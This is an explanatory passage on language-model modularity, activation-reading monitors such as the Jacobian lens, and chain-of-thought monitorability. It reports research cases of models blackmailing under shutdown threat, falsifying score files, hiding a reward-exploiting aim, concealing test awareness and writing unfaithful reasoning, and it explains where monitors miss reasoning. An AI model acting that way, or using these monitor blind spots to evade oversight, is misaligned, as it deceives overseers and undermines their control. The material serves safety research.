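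Text recombines abilities in a similar way, with the same grammar appearing in recipes, proofs and detective stories. But each training step for a large language model usually averages over many passages, so the overall goal changes much less from step to step than it did in the simulations. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* proposes a mechanism that fits language models better. In its simulations, modules arose when one network had to gain new patterns of activity while preserving old ones, even if the goal did not keep changing. Han and colleagues similarly argue that separation protects existing abilities during learning.

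Neither result is guaranteed. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* found no increase in modularity when the whole target alternated, under any combination of parameters it tried. A version in which only half of the genes took part didn't produce modules either. The paper's networks differed from the earlier ones in how they represented interactions between genes and in whether they met their targets one after another or together. Several goals evidently don't produce modules without the right kind of network and training.

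A network can develop units that respond selectively to a category missing from its training data. *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* describes a version of AlexNet that was trained without faces but still developed a face-selective channel. Its responses to different faces were less similar than in ordinary AlexNet, with a difference of 0.16 on the study's similarity measure. The difference was 0.005 for bowling pins, which neither network had been trained on. Training on faces therefore changed how the network represented them. Similarly, a language model trained without sums might still have units that respond to numbers, so an experiment that changes the training data needs to test what those units do.

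Experiments that change a language model's training data are more directly relevant, but they also have to measure whether language and reasoning use separate components. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compares models trained on natural language with models trained on code, but it examines how closely their internal representations match the brain, not this separation.

### What agreement between models can show

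Han and colleagues compare the emergence of modules in both brains and language models to convergent evolution. Bats and whales evolved echolocation separately, which suggests that it solves a problem they share. The pattern of overlap between tasks was also similar across the six language models, with an average rank correlation of 0.70 between pairs of models, where 1 means the same ordering.

The agreement among the six models makes it unlikely that the separation is an accident of one training run, but the cause is still unclear. All six are transformers that learned to predict text and were then trained to follow instructions. Their training data probably contains much of the same web text, and the six include two pairs of models from the same family. We would expect models this similar to agree whether the separation came from the architecture, the statistics of the training data or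 the demands of the task.

The comparison with the brain is more informative because brains have a very different structure and learn differently. But brains and models aren't independent cases, since people wrote most of the text that the models learned from. Human writing may reflect divisions in human thought, with formal proofs in one kind of document and discussions of feelings in another. A model could learn that division from the text even if its tasks didn't require it.

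The comparison with GPT-2 can't identify the cause either, because GPT-2 differs from the six models in size and training as well as in reasoning ability. But GPT-2 is also a transformer and doesn't show their division among kinds of reasoning, which suggests that the basic design alone doesn't produce it. A fairer comparison would use models of the same size and vary only the amount of reasoning material in their training data.

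Researchers could use checkpoints from a single training run to track when a model learns each task and when its neurons separate. The Allen Institute for AI has released such checkpoints for OLMo 2, and Han and colleagues' study includes an instruction-trained OLMo 2 model. If the neurons separated before the model could do the tasks, the separation couldn't be a result of solving them well. If both happened together, the cause would remain uncertain, because the amount of training also changes between checkpoints.

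### An experiment that could separate the causes

A more decisive experiment would train several architectures on several controlled corpora. The architectures could include a standard transformer, a transformer with a penalty on neural activity, a state-space model and an LSTM. Pasquiou and colleagues set a precedent by controlling the type and size of the corpus when they compared architectures, although they measured how well the models fit brain data, not the separation between language and reasoning.

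Each model would learn the same amount of grammar and arithmetic from one of three artificial corpora:

- In the *free* corpus, every kind of sum appears in every kind of sentence.
- The *paired* corpus contains the same sums and sentences, but each kind of sum appears in only one kind of sentence.
- The *shared-rule* corpus keeps the free pairing but uses an invented grammar whose clauses nest in the same way as brackets in the sums, so one mechanism could help with both.

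Training ten models with different random seeds for each combination would require 4 × 3 × 10 = 120 models. Several seeds are needed because a difference between two individual models could be due to chance. In Han and colleagues' six models, overlap within domains averaged 4.4 times the overlap across domains, with a standard deviation of 0.9. If this ratio varied by a similar amount between seeds, differences much smaller than 1 would be hard to detect with ten seeds per combination.

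Researchers would compare the models at equal accuracy, so that differences in ability couldn't explain the results. They would test them on the same problems, using only combinations of sums and sentences that appear in the relevant corpora. They would then ablate the components for each task and measure the damage to both. If only one cause mattered, the results should look like this:

| Cause | Different architectures | Free or paired corpus | Shared-rule corpus |
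|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Separation changes | Little change | Little change |
| Corpus statistics | Little change | Separation changes | Little change |
| Task demands | Little change | Little change | Separation falls |

It would also be useful to know whether arithmetic and grammar become more mixed or more separate in the paired corpus. Dorrell and colleagues' theory predicts more mixing because some combinations are missing. But if neurons mainly respond to a passage's style, the pairing could make arithmetic and grammar look more separate.

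The separation may well depend on both architecture and training data. For instance, the paired corpus might increase mixing only in the transformer with a penalty on activity. The experiment should also compare optimizers, at least in the standard transformer, because Adam scales the update to each weight individually, which could favour separate neurons. Small models trained on artificial text may not behave like large commercial ones, so any strong effect would need a follow-up at a larger scale.

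### Why a new corpus or fine-tuning could change the division

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, can change the separation between language and reasoning components even when the architecture stays the same. Under the interference formula, training on task A has little immediate effect on task B if the dot product of their gradients is near zero. But that product depends on the examples and the current weights, so fine-tuning can change it. New training text could combine abilities that rarely appeared together before, or cause the model to use language neurons for a new kind of reasoning.

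The models Han and colleagues studied had already received instruction training, so the division can exist after at least that kind of fine-tuning. Their study can't show whether the division was stronger or weaker before that training. Training a model to produce long chains of reasoning could have a different effect, because the model learns from a different kind of text, much of which it may have written itself.

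A division caused by task demands should be more durable, since a new model would still need to do the same tasks. Even then, only the degree of separation would probably carry over. Two models trained from different random seeds can use different neurons for the same task, so engineers would need to locate the components again in each new model. They would also need to repeat the ablation tests after fine-tuning before relying on an old list of neurons.

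## Reading a model's reasoning from its internal activations

To monitor a model's reasoning, someone has to translate its activations into a form that a person or another program can understand, and then check that the translation covers the reasoning that matters. Knowing which neurons the model uses for arithmetic isn't enough, because that doesn't show whether it is adding up a grocery bill or calculating a dose of poison.

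### From activations to an alarm

A monitor reads the residual stream at chosen layers and token positions. The simplest kind is a linear probe. To build one, researchers collect activations from two sets of inputs, such as safety tests and ordinary requests, and find a direction w that separates the two sets of activations. One choice of w is the difference between their averages. For a new activation h, the monitor computes the score w · h and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

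In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) point out that a probe covers only the concept a researcher chose in advance, and that it may pick up information the model encodes but never uses. Their alternative, the Jacobian lens, turns an activation into a ranked list of words without a preselected concept.

### How the Jacobian lens works

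The lens is based on a question about cause and effect. If the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t changed slightly, what would the model become more likely to say, either at that position or later? A small change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final vector at position t and at every later position t′. The Jacobian is the matrix that gives the size of this shift, entry by entry. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and over 1,000 passages of ordinary text:

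J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

They then apply the average matrix to the activation they want to read:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The matrix W_U is the model's own unembedding, which turns a final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The norm step rescales the vector first, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

The averaging over many passages is meant to remove effects specific to one context. A representation of a spider may make "eight" more likely in a question about legs and "web" more likely in a story about a barn. These effects should largely average out, leaving a general tendency to make the word "spider" more likely.

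Suppose a model has two entries in its residual stream and three words in its vocabulary, and we leave out the norm step. If the rows of J_ℓ are (0.5, 0) and (1, 2), and the activation h_ℓ is (2, 1), then J_ℓ h_ℓ is (1, 4). With unembedding vectors of (0, 1) for "spider", (1, 0.5) for "legs" and (1, −1) for "bank", the scores are 4, 3 and −3. Softmax gives "spider" 73%, "legs" 27% and "bank" nearly 0%. An older method called the logit lens applies the unembedding directly to (2, 1), which ranks "legs" first with a score of 2.5. This method assumes that all layers represent information in the same way. Gurnee and colleagues found that this assumption works fairly well in late layers but badly in earlier ones.

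Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it answered correctly with 49. The intermediate results, 21 and 42, appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the lens, 21 reached the top of the list about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the last few layers. The researchers also altered each value at different depths, and the model's answer changed when they did so at about the depths where the lens had shown that value. An observer could therefore have read the steps of this calculation from the activations.

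### Checking that the model uses what the lens reads

A word read from a model's activations might be only a by-product of its reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping one concept for another inside the model. Each token has its own lens vector, a direction in the residual stream. They measured how much of the activation lay along the vectors for two words, swapped the two amounts, left the rest of the activation unchanged, and let the model continue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally answers 8 when asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. When they replaced "spider" with "ant", it answered 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

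The J-space is the researchers' name for the part of the activations that the lens captures. At each layer, it contains every positively weighted sum of a small number of lens vectors, usually no more than 25. It therefore consists of patterns across shared units and has no neurons of its own. It carries readable content from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers and never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the activations.

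The J-space carried most of the causal effect in these questions. The researchers made a probe for each unstated concept by averaging activations, without using the lens, and split the probe into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 questions, although it typically made up only 10–15% of the probe's variance. Swapping the outside part did so in 28%. That figure fell to 6% when they also held the concept's J-space contents at their original values, so most of the outside part's effect had passed through the J-space later on.

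### What survives when the J-space is suppressed

Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the J-space more broadly in Sonnet 4.5. At every token position, across a band of layers, they found the ten most active lens vectors and removed the activation's component along each. They tested the model on 14 tasks, using three different bands of layers for what they called light, medium and heavy ablation.

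Even heavy ablation hardly affected the model's ability to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, classify sentiment, find the odd one out, extract an answer from a passage, or answer multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. Accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell almost to zero. Performance on analogies, summaries, translation, sonnets and decoding a simple cipher all fell well below that of the intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working than when it had to answer directly.

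Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the study for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve the J-space, but the results are more mixed. Performance held up on multiple-choice knowledge questions but fell below the intact smaller model's on TriviaQA, where a model has to produce the answer itself. Recognizing a fact and retrieving it may depend on the J-space to different degrees.

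Translation and summarizing are ordinarily considered language tasks too, so the ablation didn't separate language from reasoning. It came closer to separating routine processing from tasks in which the model has to work out something unstated and then use it. Still, it provides half of a double dissociation because it impaired reasoning and spared grammar, which no lesion in AlKhamissi and colleagues' experiments did.

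The experiment's design may have helped to preserve fluent writing, though. To avoid simply blocking the model's next word, the researchers exempted any token among the intact model's ten most likely continuations. This was sensible for studying hidden reasoning, but it also protected the representations of words the model was about to write.

A more targeted experiment avoids this problem and makes it less likely that harder tasks suffered only because they are more fragile. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in a language that the text never named, and swapped that language's lens vector with another language's. All the tasks in the table depend on recognizing that the passage is in Spanish.

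| Task | Normal answer | After swapping "Spanish" for "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway through | Yes | Yes |

The results were similar across eight passages. The language's name appeared in the lens about equally often in all the tasks, but the model used that representation only to name the language or to answer another question about it. A monitor would have seen "Spanish" each time and couldn't have told from the word alone whether the model was relying on it.

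A model can also use information that the lens doesn't show, and the same information can become readable when the task changes. Sonnet 4.5 keeps track of how many characters are in a line so that it can break lines at a regular width. When it was continuing a passage, no numbers appeared in the lens, and replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65.

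### Reasoning in a word-like format

These experiments separate fluent writing from more deliberate reasoning, but the reasoning they reveal still involves language. Each lens vector corresponds to a token, usually a word or part of one. When Gurnee and colleagues asked a model in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the English words "big" and "bigger" appeared in the middle layers. Swapping them for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer from the character for "big" to the one for "long".

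This differs from Varley and colleagues' patients, who suggest that arithmetic can survive a severe loss of language. A model that lost its word-like representations would probably lose much of its multi-step reasoning too. That is compatible with Han and colleagues' finding that zeroing the top language neurons hardly affected reasoning, because most of their language tasks tested whether a word was singular or plural. Grammar could have largely separate components while word meanings serve both language and reasoning. Mahowald and colleagues count knowing what words mean as formal competence, yet the model here seems to use representations of word meaning for reasoning, which they count as functional competence.

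The lens gives an unordered list, so "word-like" doesn't mean that the model composes silent sentences. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear together without any indication of how they are related. The format may also look more verbal than it is, because the researchers built the lens from the vocabulary, so it can only find representations that match vocabulary entries. In the early layers of the J-space, some features found by another method had stronger effects on the next layer than the lens vectors did. The researchers take this as a sign that single tokens only approximate the representations the model uses.

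### What the lens showed in safety tests

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model working as an email assistant reads emails revealing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to Sonnet 4.5 while it read these emails, before it had written anything. The lens showed "leverage" and "scandal" for the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" for the shutdown notice. "Fake" and "fictional" also appeared early on, which suggests that the model had recognized the situation as staged.

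The researchers removed the lens vectors for 28 such words, including "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", and ran each of six versions of the test 30 times. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%. Attempts at blackmail rose from 0 of 180 runs to 13. This is good evidence that recognizing the test contributed to the model's good behaviour, although the model still did not attempt blackmail in 93% of the altered runs. The researchers compared the altered model with the intact one, so general disruption could have caused some of the 13 attempts. Removing an equal number of unrelated vectors would help show whether it did.

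The lens produced similar readouts in other tests. When Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance and instead edited the file of scores, "manipulation" appeared in the readout as the model typed the false values. When Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results, the readout included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", but the model didn't mention the results in its reply. In both cases, the lens gave a reviewer information that the model's text didn't.

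These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the lens would help. Researchers can test it more systematically on models deliberately trained to misbehave. One such model was first trained on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, and finally received safety training. Gurnee and colleagues gave it 40 ordinary coding requests, made each reply begin with "I", and counted words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" among the top ten in the lens. The lens showed many such words for this model, even when the request gave it no opportunity to cheat, and almost none for the comparison model.

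However, the words were already common after the model was trained on the documents and before reinforcement learning. At that stage, they might reflect what the model had learned about cheating more than an intention to cheat. Reinforcement learning strengthened the signal and safety training weakened it, as one would expect if the lens tracked the model's disposition to cheat. But a reviewer couldn't tell the two explanations apart using only a list of words.

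A second model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and to hide this aim. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 words even when it was asked to multiply 17 by 23. They never appeared in the comparison model, and the logit lens found neither word. But the researchers already knew the hidden aim. An auditor who didn't would have had to notice two fairly ordinary words among many others.

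### False alarms and low base rates

A word can appear in the lens for harmless reasons. Asking Claude not to think about something put the concept in the J-space about as often as mentioning it did. In both cases, the concept reached the top of the list on most trials for two of the three kinds of task. An alarm for "blackmail" might therefore go off whenever a model reads a news story about blackmail or an instruction never to commit it.

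The model's behaviour may not follow the readout. Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 begin its answer by choosing an option it had previously rejected. "BUT" then appeared strongly in the lens, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had been given. The researchers describe this as an objection the model doesn't voice, but it would have been of little use to a monitor trying to predict what the model did next.

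Probes and the lens can also measure different things. When the researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 some JavaScript code and told it to imagine the code was in Python, "Python" rose sharply in the lens. A probe for Python code, with its J-space part removed, hardly responded, though it did respond to real Python code. The probe for tense responded strongly to a sentence in the past tense, although "past" stayed far down the lens's list. A monitor that combined the two could therefore detect more than either alone, but its designers would need to decide which kind of information should trigger an alarm.

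Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to score whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. The score is the average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" in the lens minus the average for 100 unrelated words. They compared this score with the output of a natural-language autoencoder, a trained system that describes activations in sentences, which had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in transcripts from Opus 4.6. The lens score separated flagged from unflagged positions with an AUC of 0.853, meaning that a random flagged position scored higher than a random unflagged one about 85% of the time.

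Flagged positions are so rare that most of the score's alarms would be false. An AUC of 0.85 roughly allows a threshold that catches three quarters of the flagged positions and also goes off at a fifth of the others. Over all 94,000 positions, that threshold would produce about 150 correct alarms and nearly 19,000 false ones. The score is more useful for comparing groups of transcripts, where such errors can average out. For instance, when researchers rewrote test prompts to look more like real requests, the average score fell in all 11 sets of tests, significantly in eight.

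One way to deal with many weak signals is to have another model investigate them. Gurnee and colleagues gave an automated investigator lens readouts and asked it to judge 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 had represented in six transcripts. On four transcripts, it did about as well with the lens as with descriptions from the autoencoder. On the other two it did worse with the lens, scoring 4.5 out of 10 on one and 6.0 on the other, compared with 10.0 and 9.9 with the autoencoder. The comparison favoured the autoencoder because the correct answers came from an earlier study that had used it. With only six transcripts, the experiment is more a test of feasibility than a measure of reliability.

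### Reasoning that the lens can miss

The basic lens has vectors only for single tokens. "Blackmail" is more than one token, so in the email test it appeared as "black". A reviewer can guess the rest of that word, but a less familiar plan might leave no recognizable fragment. Gurnee and colleagues tried two extensions. The template lens has one vector for each of about 12,700 common words, including multi-token words, and it returned "blackmail" directly. However, it sometimes shows the final answer too early and misses the intermediate steps. The oracle lens uses additional trained models to produce short phrases, such as "expose his affair and" at one point in the emails. It can express relations between concepts, but it requires much more computation, and its phrases accounted for only 31% of the variation in Haiku 4.5's activations, after a rescaling.

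The lens also misses some steps whose results it shows. When Sonnet 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, swapping 21 or 42 for another number changed the answer accordingly, but swapping 4 or 17 had essentially no effect. The model apparently did the first addition outside the J-space and then placed the result there, so someone using the lens would have seen 21 but not how the model got it.

Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and the researchers don't know whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or the lens fails to read it. Some readouts from later layers also make no sense to them, and they can't predict which tasks will use the J-space, so they don't claim that the lens is sufficient for monitoring. They warn that a harmful behaviour could become automatic if training reinforced it often enough, and might then bypass the J-space,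 as line breaking does.

### Changing what the model has in mind

If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, training it to say something different when asked to reflect might change its behaviour even when it isn't asked. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with a method they call counterfactual reflection training. They took 10,000 tasks, stopped Haiku 4.5 partway through each one, and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model wrote a reflection on its situation with ethical principles from Anthropic's written guidelines in its context. The researchers then trained the model to produce the same reflection without the principles. They didn't train it on its behaviour in the tasks.

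The researchers tested the trained model without asking it to reflect. In one test, they placed it in transcripts where an agent had made up a software bug, and asked it for a progress report. In the other, they gave it a professional role with a hidden instruction to deceive the user. The table gives average dishonesty scores from 0 to 1. "Ethics words removed" means they ablated the lens vectors for words about ethics and reflection that had become more active after training.

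| Test | Original model | Trained model | Original, ethics words removed | Trained, ethics words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instruction | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

On the first test, removing the words cancelled most of the improvement and left the original model unchanged, which is strong evidence that the new J-space contents caused the improvement. The second test is less clear. Removing the words made both models more dishonest and narrowed the gap between them only from 0.33 to 0.25, so about three quarters of the benefit seems to come from words that weren't on the list or from changes the lens doesn't capture.

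If training can fill the J-space with words such as "honest" and "integrity", a reviewer monitoring the model can't treat those words as independent evidence of good behaviour. The words did influence what the model wrote in the first test, but it took an ablation to establish that. If a developer rewarded a model directly for reassuring readouts, those words might appear even when the model wasn't honest.

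### Outside assessments

Anthropic invited three responses from outside researchers, collected in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). They disagree less about the experiments than about how to interpret them. The "global workspace" in the study's title refers to a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes a small amount of information available to many specialized systems at once. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop a leading version of that theory, call the finding a landmark. Their response was not a fully independent review, since it grew out of several rounds of discussion with the Anthropic team, which ran some of the experiments they proposed.

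Dehaene and Naccache also suspect that the J-space may contain mistaken explanations of the model's behaviour, although they say the evidence isn't yet sufficient. People often give sincere but mistaken explanations of their own behaviour, and earlier work by the same Anthropic group found that a model's account of how it had added two numbers had little to do with its actual method. If they are right about the J-space, a monitor could accurately read a model's internal explanation and still be wrong about the cause of its decision.

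The second response, by Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, questions whether the J-space is a global workspace in the full sense. In the traditional theory, a workspace connects modules that do sophisticated work on their own. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown such modules outside the J-space, and a language model may instead consist of many overlapping circuits. Butlin and his co-authors consider the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models from this kind of research, but remain very uncertain whether the models have experiences. Monitoring doesn't depend on the answer, since it only requires identifying which representations affect the model's decisions.

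Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internal mechanisms of language models, wrote the third response. According to Anthropic, he independently replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights. The replication matters because outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude itself. Anthropic has released code for the lens so other groups can test it on open models.

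### How much of the decision bypasses the monitor?

Even a readable component may not carry all the reasoning behind a harmful decision, so a monitor's developers need to measure how much of it takes another route. They could compare a situation that tempts the model to misbehave with a closely matched harmless one, and then run the tempting situation again while holding the monitored component at its values from the harmless one. If p_T, p_H and p_C are the rates of misbehaviour in these three conditions, the share that bypasses the component is

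B = (p_C − p_H) / (p_T − p_H)

For example, suppose a model misbehaves in 60% of tempting runs, 2% of harmless runs, and 31% of tempting runs with the monitored component held fixed. Temptation raises misbehavior by 58 percentage points normally and by 29 points with the component fixed. B is therefore 29/58, or 50%, so half of the temptation's effect can reach the decision without passing through that component.

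B can overstate what a monitor would miss in normal use. If two routes carry the same plan, the model may switch to the second when the first is held fixed, even though the monitor would normally have detected the plan in the first. The second route still matters, because further training could lead the model to rely on it alone. Holding a component fixed might also damage the model in ways unrelated to the plan, so the experiment needs a control in which researchers hold fixed an unrelated component of similar size.

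In a similar test on questions with one unstated step, swapping the J-space part of a concept's probe changed the answer in 61% of cases, compared with only 6% for swapping the rest of the probe while holding the concept's J-space contents fixed. But for line breaks and for continuing a Spanish passage, nearly all the computation bypassed the J-space. The blackmail experiment doesn't give a value of B for the decision to commit blackmail, because it removed the signs that the model had recognized a test rather than the plan itself. Developers would have to measure B separately for each kind of harmful decision they want to catch, and again after any training that gives the model more practice at the behaviour.

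## What separation means for monitoring written reasoning

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before answering. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and it is much easier to read than a model's activations. A model asked to multiply 17 by 23, for example, might write "23 × 10 = 230, 23 × 7 = 161, 230 + 161 = 391" and then answer 391. A person or another model can check the steps for signs of trouble, such as a plan to falsify test results.

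Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a model's written reasoning might be revealing because developers usually reward only the final answer during reinforcement learning. Training therefore puts little pressure on the model to make its reasoning steps look innocent. Models that exploited flaws in their training rewards have written phrases such as "Let's hack" in their reasoning. But reading the steps is useful only if they reflect the reasoning behind what the model does.

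### Working memory or report

The text in the multiplication example could serve either of two purposes. The model may need it as working memory, writing down 230 and 161 and reading them back to get the sum. In that case, changing 161 to 171 before the last step should change the answer to 401. Alternatively, the model may have computed 391 internally before writing anything. The text is then only a report, and the model could give the right answer without it. The words are the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell which purpose they serve.

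A model's report of its reasoning can be accurate, but the model's answer doesn't depend on that accuracy. Korbak and colleagues make a related distinction between the necessity and the propensity to think out loud. Some of a model's reasoning has to appear in the text if it can't finish a task without writing, but further training could change a mere tendency to write.

### The case that separation weakens monitoring

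If inference and language production run in separate components, the language components could write a fluent explanation whether or not it matches the inference. In Han and colleagues' rubber-band example, the damaged model's fluency was no evidence that its inference was working. Conversely, some people with severe aphasia can still calculate despite having little language.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) distinguishes a model's written chain of thought, Z_T, from its internal computation, Z_L. Both follow from the prompt, X, and both can affect the output. A monitor that reads only X and Z_T can miss anything that influences the output through Z_L alone. According to the separation argument, a model with separate reasoning components can do more of its inference in Z_L.

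That last step is weaker than it looks, because separate components can still pass accurate information to each other, and in a transformer they all write to the same residual stream. A model without separate components could also learn to write the kind of explanation people expect, regardless of what led to its answer. Separation does remove one reason to trust the text, namely that the same machinery produced both the text and the answer. Experiments are needed to measure how often the text differs from the reasoning that led to the answer.

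### Why long problems still require writing

The main reply, which can be called the depth argument, is that a model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes the next token. During one forward pass, a single run through the layers, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Attention heads can read earlier positions, but only what those positions held on entering the same layer. A result that first appears in a late layer can return to the early layers only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back.

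Claude Opus 4.5 used most of its layers to work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 internally. It would probably run out of layers on a calculation with fifty steps, each depending on the last. Korbak and colleagues conclude that a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can understand this text by default.

Dividing the neurons into language and reasoning groups doesn't add layers, so it can't remove this limit. It might even tighten it. If a model has to parse a question before reasoning about it, as Han and colleagues suggest, fewer layers remain for the reasoning.

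The limit applies only to steps that have to happen one after another. Adding 64 numbers takes 63 additions, but a model could add the numbers in pairs, then add the 32 results in pairs, and so on, finishing in six rounds. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures sequential steps by breaking a model's computation into simple operations on at most two numbers. The model's opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of these operations that doesn't pass through something readable, such as a written token.

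The upper bound is 4,490 operations for Google's Gemma 3 1B, which has about a billion parameters, and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. The larger model has about 27 times as many parameters but a bound only 2.6 times as high. Splitting layers into experts doesn't seem to add depth. Bounds from an automatic calculator, which are somewhat looser, are 4,096 for a 28-layer mixture-of-experts design and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses a similar number of parameters per token.

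Brown-Cohen and colleagues also point out that, under widely believed conjectures in complexity theory, shallow circuits can't solve certain planning problems. This supports the depth argument, but we can't use it to work out how long a plan a particular model could make without writing, because nobody knows how many of these simple operations one step of inference takes.

A chain of thought may also be incomplete, even when the model needs it to do the task. Korbak and colleagues warn that the model may leave some relevant reasoning out of the text, and that some harmful actions may need little reasoning. The depth argument is therefore most reassuring about harms that require long planning.

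### How well written steps predict what a model does

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested whether written reasoning is readable and complete. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade the chains of thought of five reasoning models on difficult benchmarks. It scored each chain from 0 to 4 for legibility (whether a person could follow it) and for coverage (whether it contained every step a person would need to reach the same answer). Average scores ranged from 97% to almost 100% of the maximum for legibility and from 95% to 99% for coverage. Scores fell when the researchers garbled the text or deleted important steps, so the grader wasn't approving everything.

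These are high scores, but the researchers graded only correct answers. High coverage also means only that the text gives a reader enough to reach the answer, and the model may not have relied on it. If a model settled on its answer first and then wrote a neat derivation, that derivation would score just as well. Emmons and colleagues chose hard tasks to make this less likely.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for this kind of after-the-fact writing. They gave multiple-choice questions to two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, and tried to predict each final answer from the reasoning so far. They used three methods:

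- A probe read the model's activations.
- Forced answering cut the reasoning short and made the model choose.
- A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the written steps and could reply that they didn't yet indicate an answer.

The table compares how quickly each method's accuracy rose as the model wrote more. A figure near zero means the monitor's accuracy rose at about the same rate as the other method's. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

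| Model | Questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS | MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On the easier questions, the probe could often predict the models' answers from their activations well before the text revealed them. On the harder ones, the monitor reading R1's text improved at almost the same rate as the probe, as the depth argument predicts. GPT-OSS fits the prediction less well, since its figures for hard questions are still about half those for easy ones. R1's low figures mean only that the monitor and the probe improved at similar rates, and the probe was still more accurate.

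Boppana and colleagues also tried stopping the models as soon as the probe was confident. This cut the text by up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and up to 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. So even on hard questions, the models didn't need some of the writing to reach the answer. In the R1 family, the probe could generally predict answers to the easier questions earlier in larger models, although the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions hardly differed. As models improve, text that once served as working memory may instead report an answer the model has already reached.

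Other experiments test whether the text mentions what influenced the answer. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, describes a study in which Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases on average, and R1 in 39%. Following a hint takes very little serial computation, so the depth argument gives no reason to expect the model to mention the hint. The text may reveal more than these percentages suggest, because Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava found that a hint can influence the written steps even when the model doesn't name it.

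Exame also reports a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model reviewed records of another's violations. The reviewer missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. An ideal monitor would never do worse with more information, because it could ignore whatever didn't help, so this one evidently used the text badly. But OpenAI's documentation doesn't include the number of records or an explanation of the result, and in other experiments reading the text helped monitors find problems.

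According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September, its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined possible causes using two indirect measures: how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they can control what they write in one. Models with lower perplexity before reasoning training tended to reason better without written steps, and some architectural changes also improved this ability. So better training can help a model do more in one pass, within the limit set by its depth.

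OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable, but it calls both measures imperfect. Инк, a Russian business outlet covering the same research, reports that in some tests, models with more control over their written reasoning were no better at avoiding detection.

### Reasoning in vectors or repeated layers

The depth argument assumes that a model has to write text to get information from its late layers back to its early ones. Some newer designs provide another route. In a continuous-thought model, the route is a vector that the model feeds back to itself. Coconut, a method from Meta, works like this, as *Ulterior Motives* (2026) describes:

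1. The model reads the question, and a marker starts a stretch of reasoning without text.
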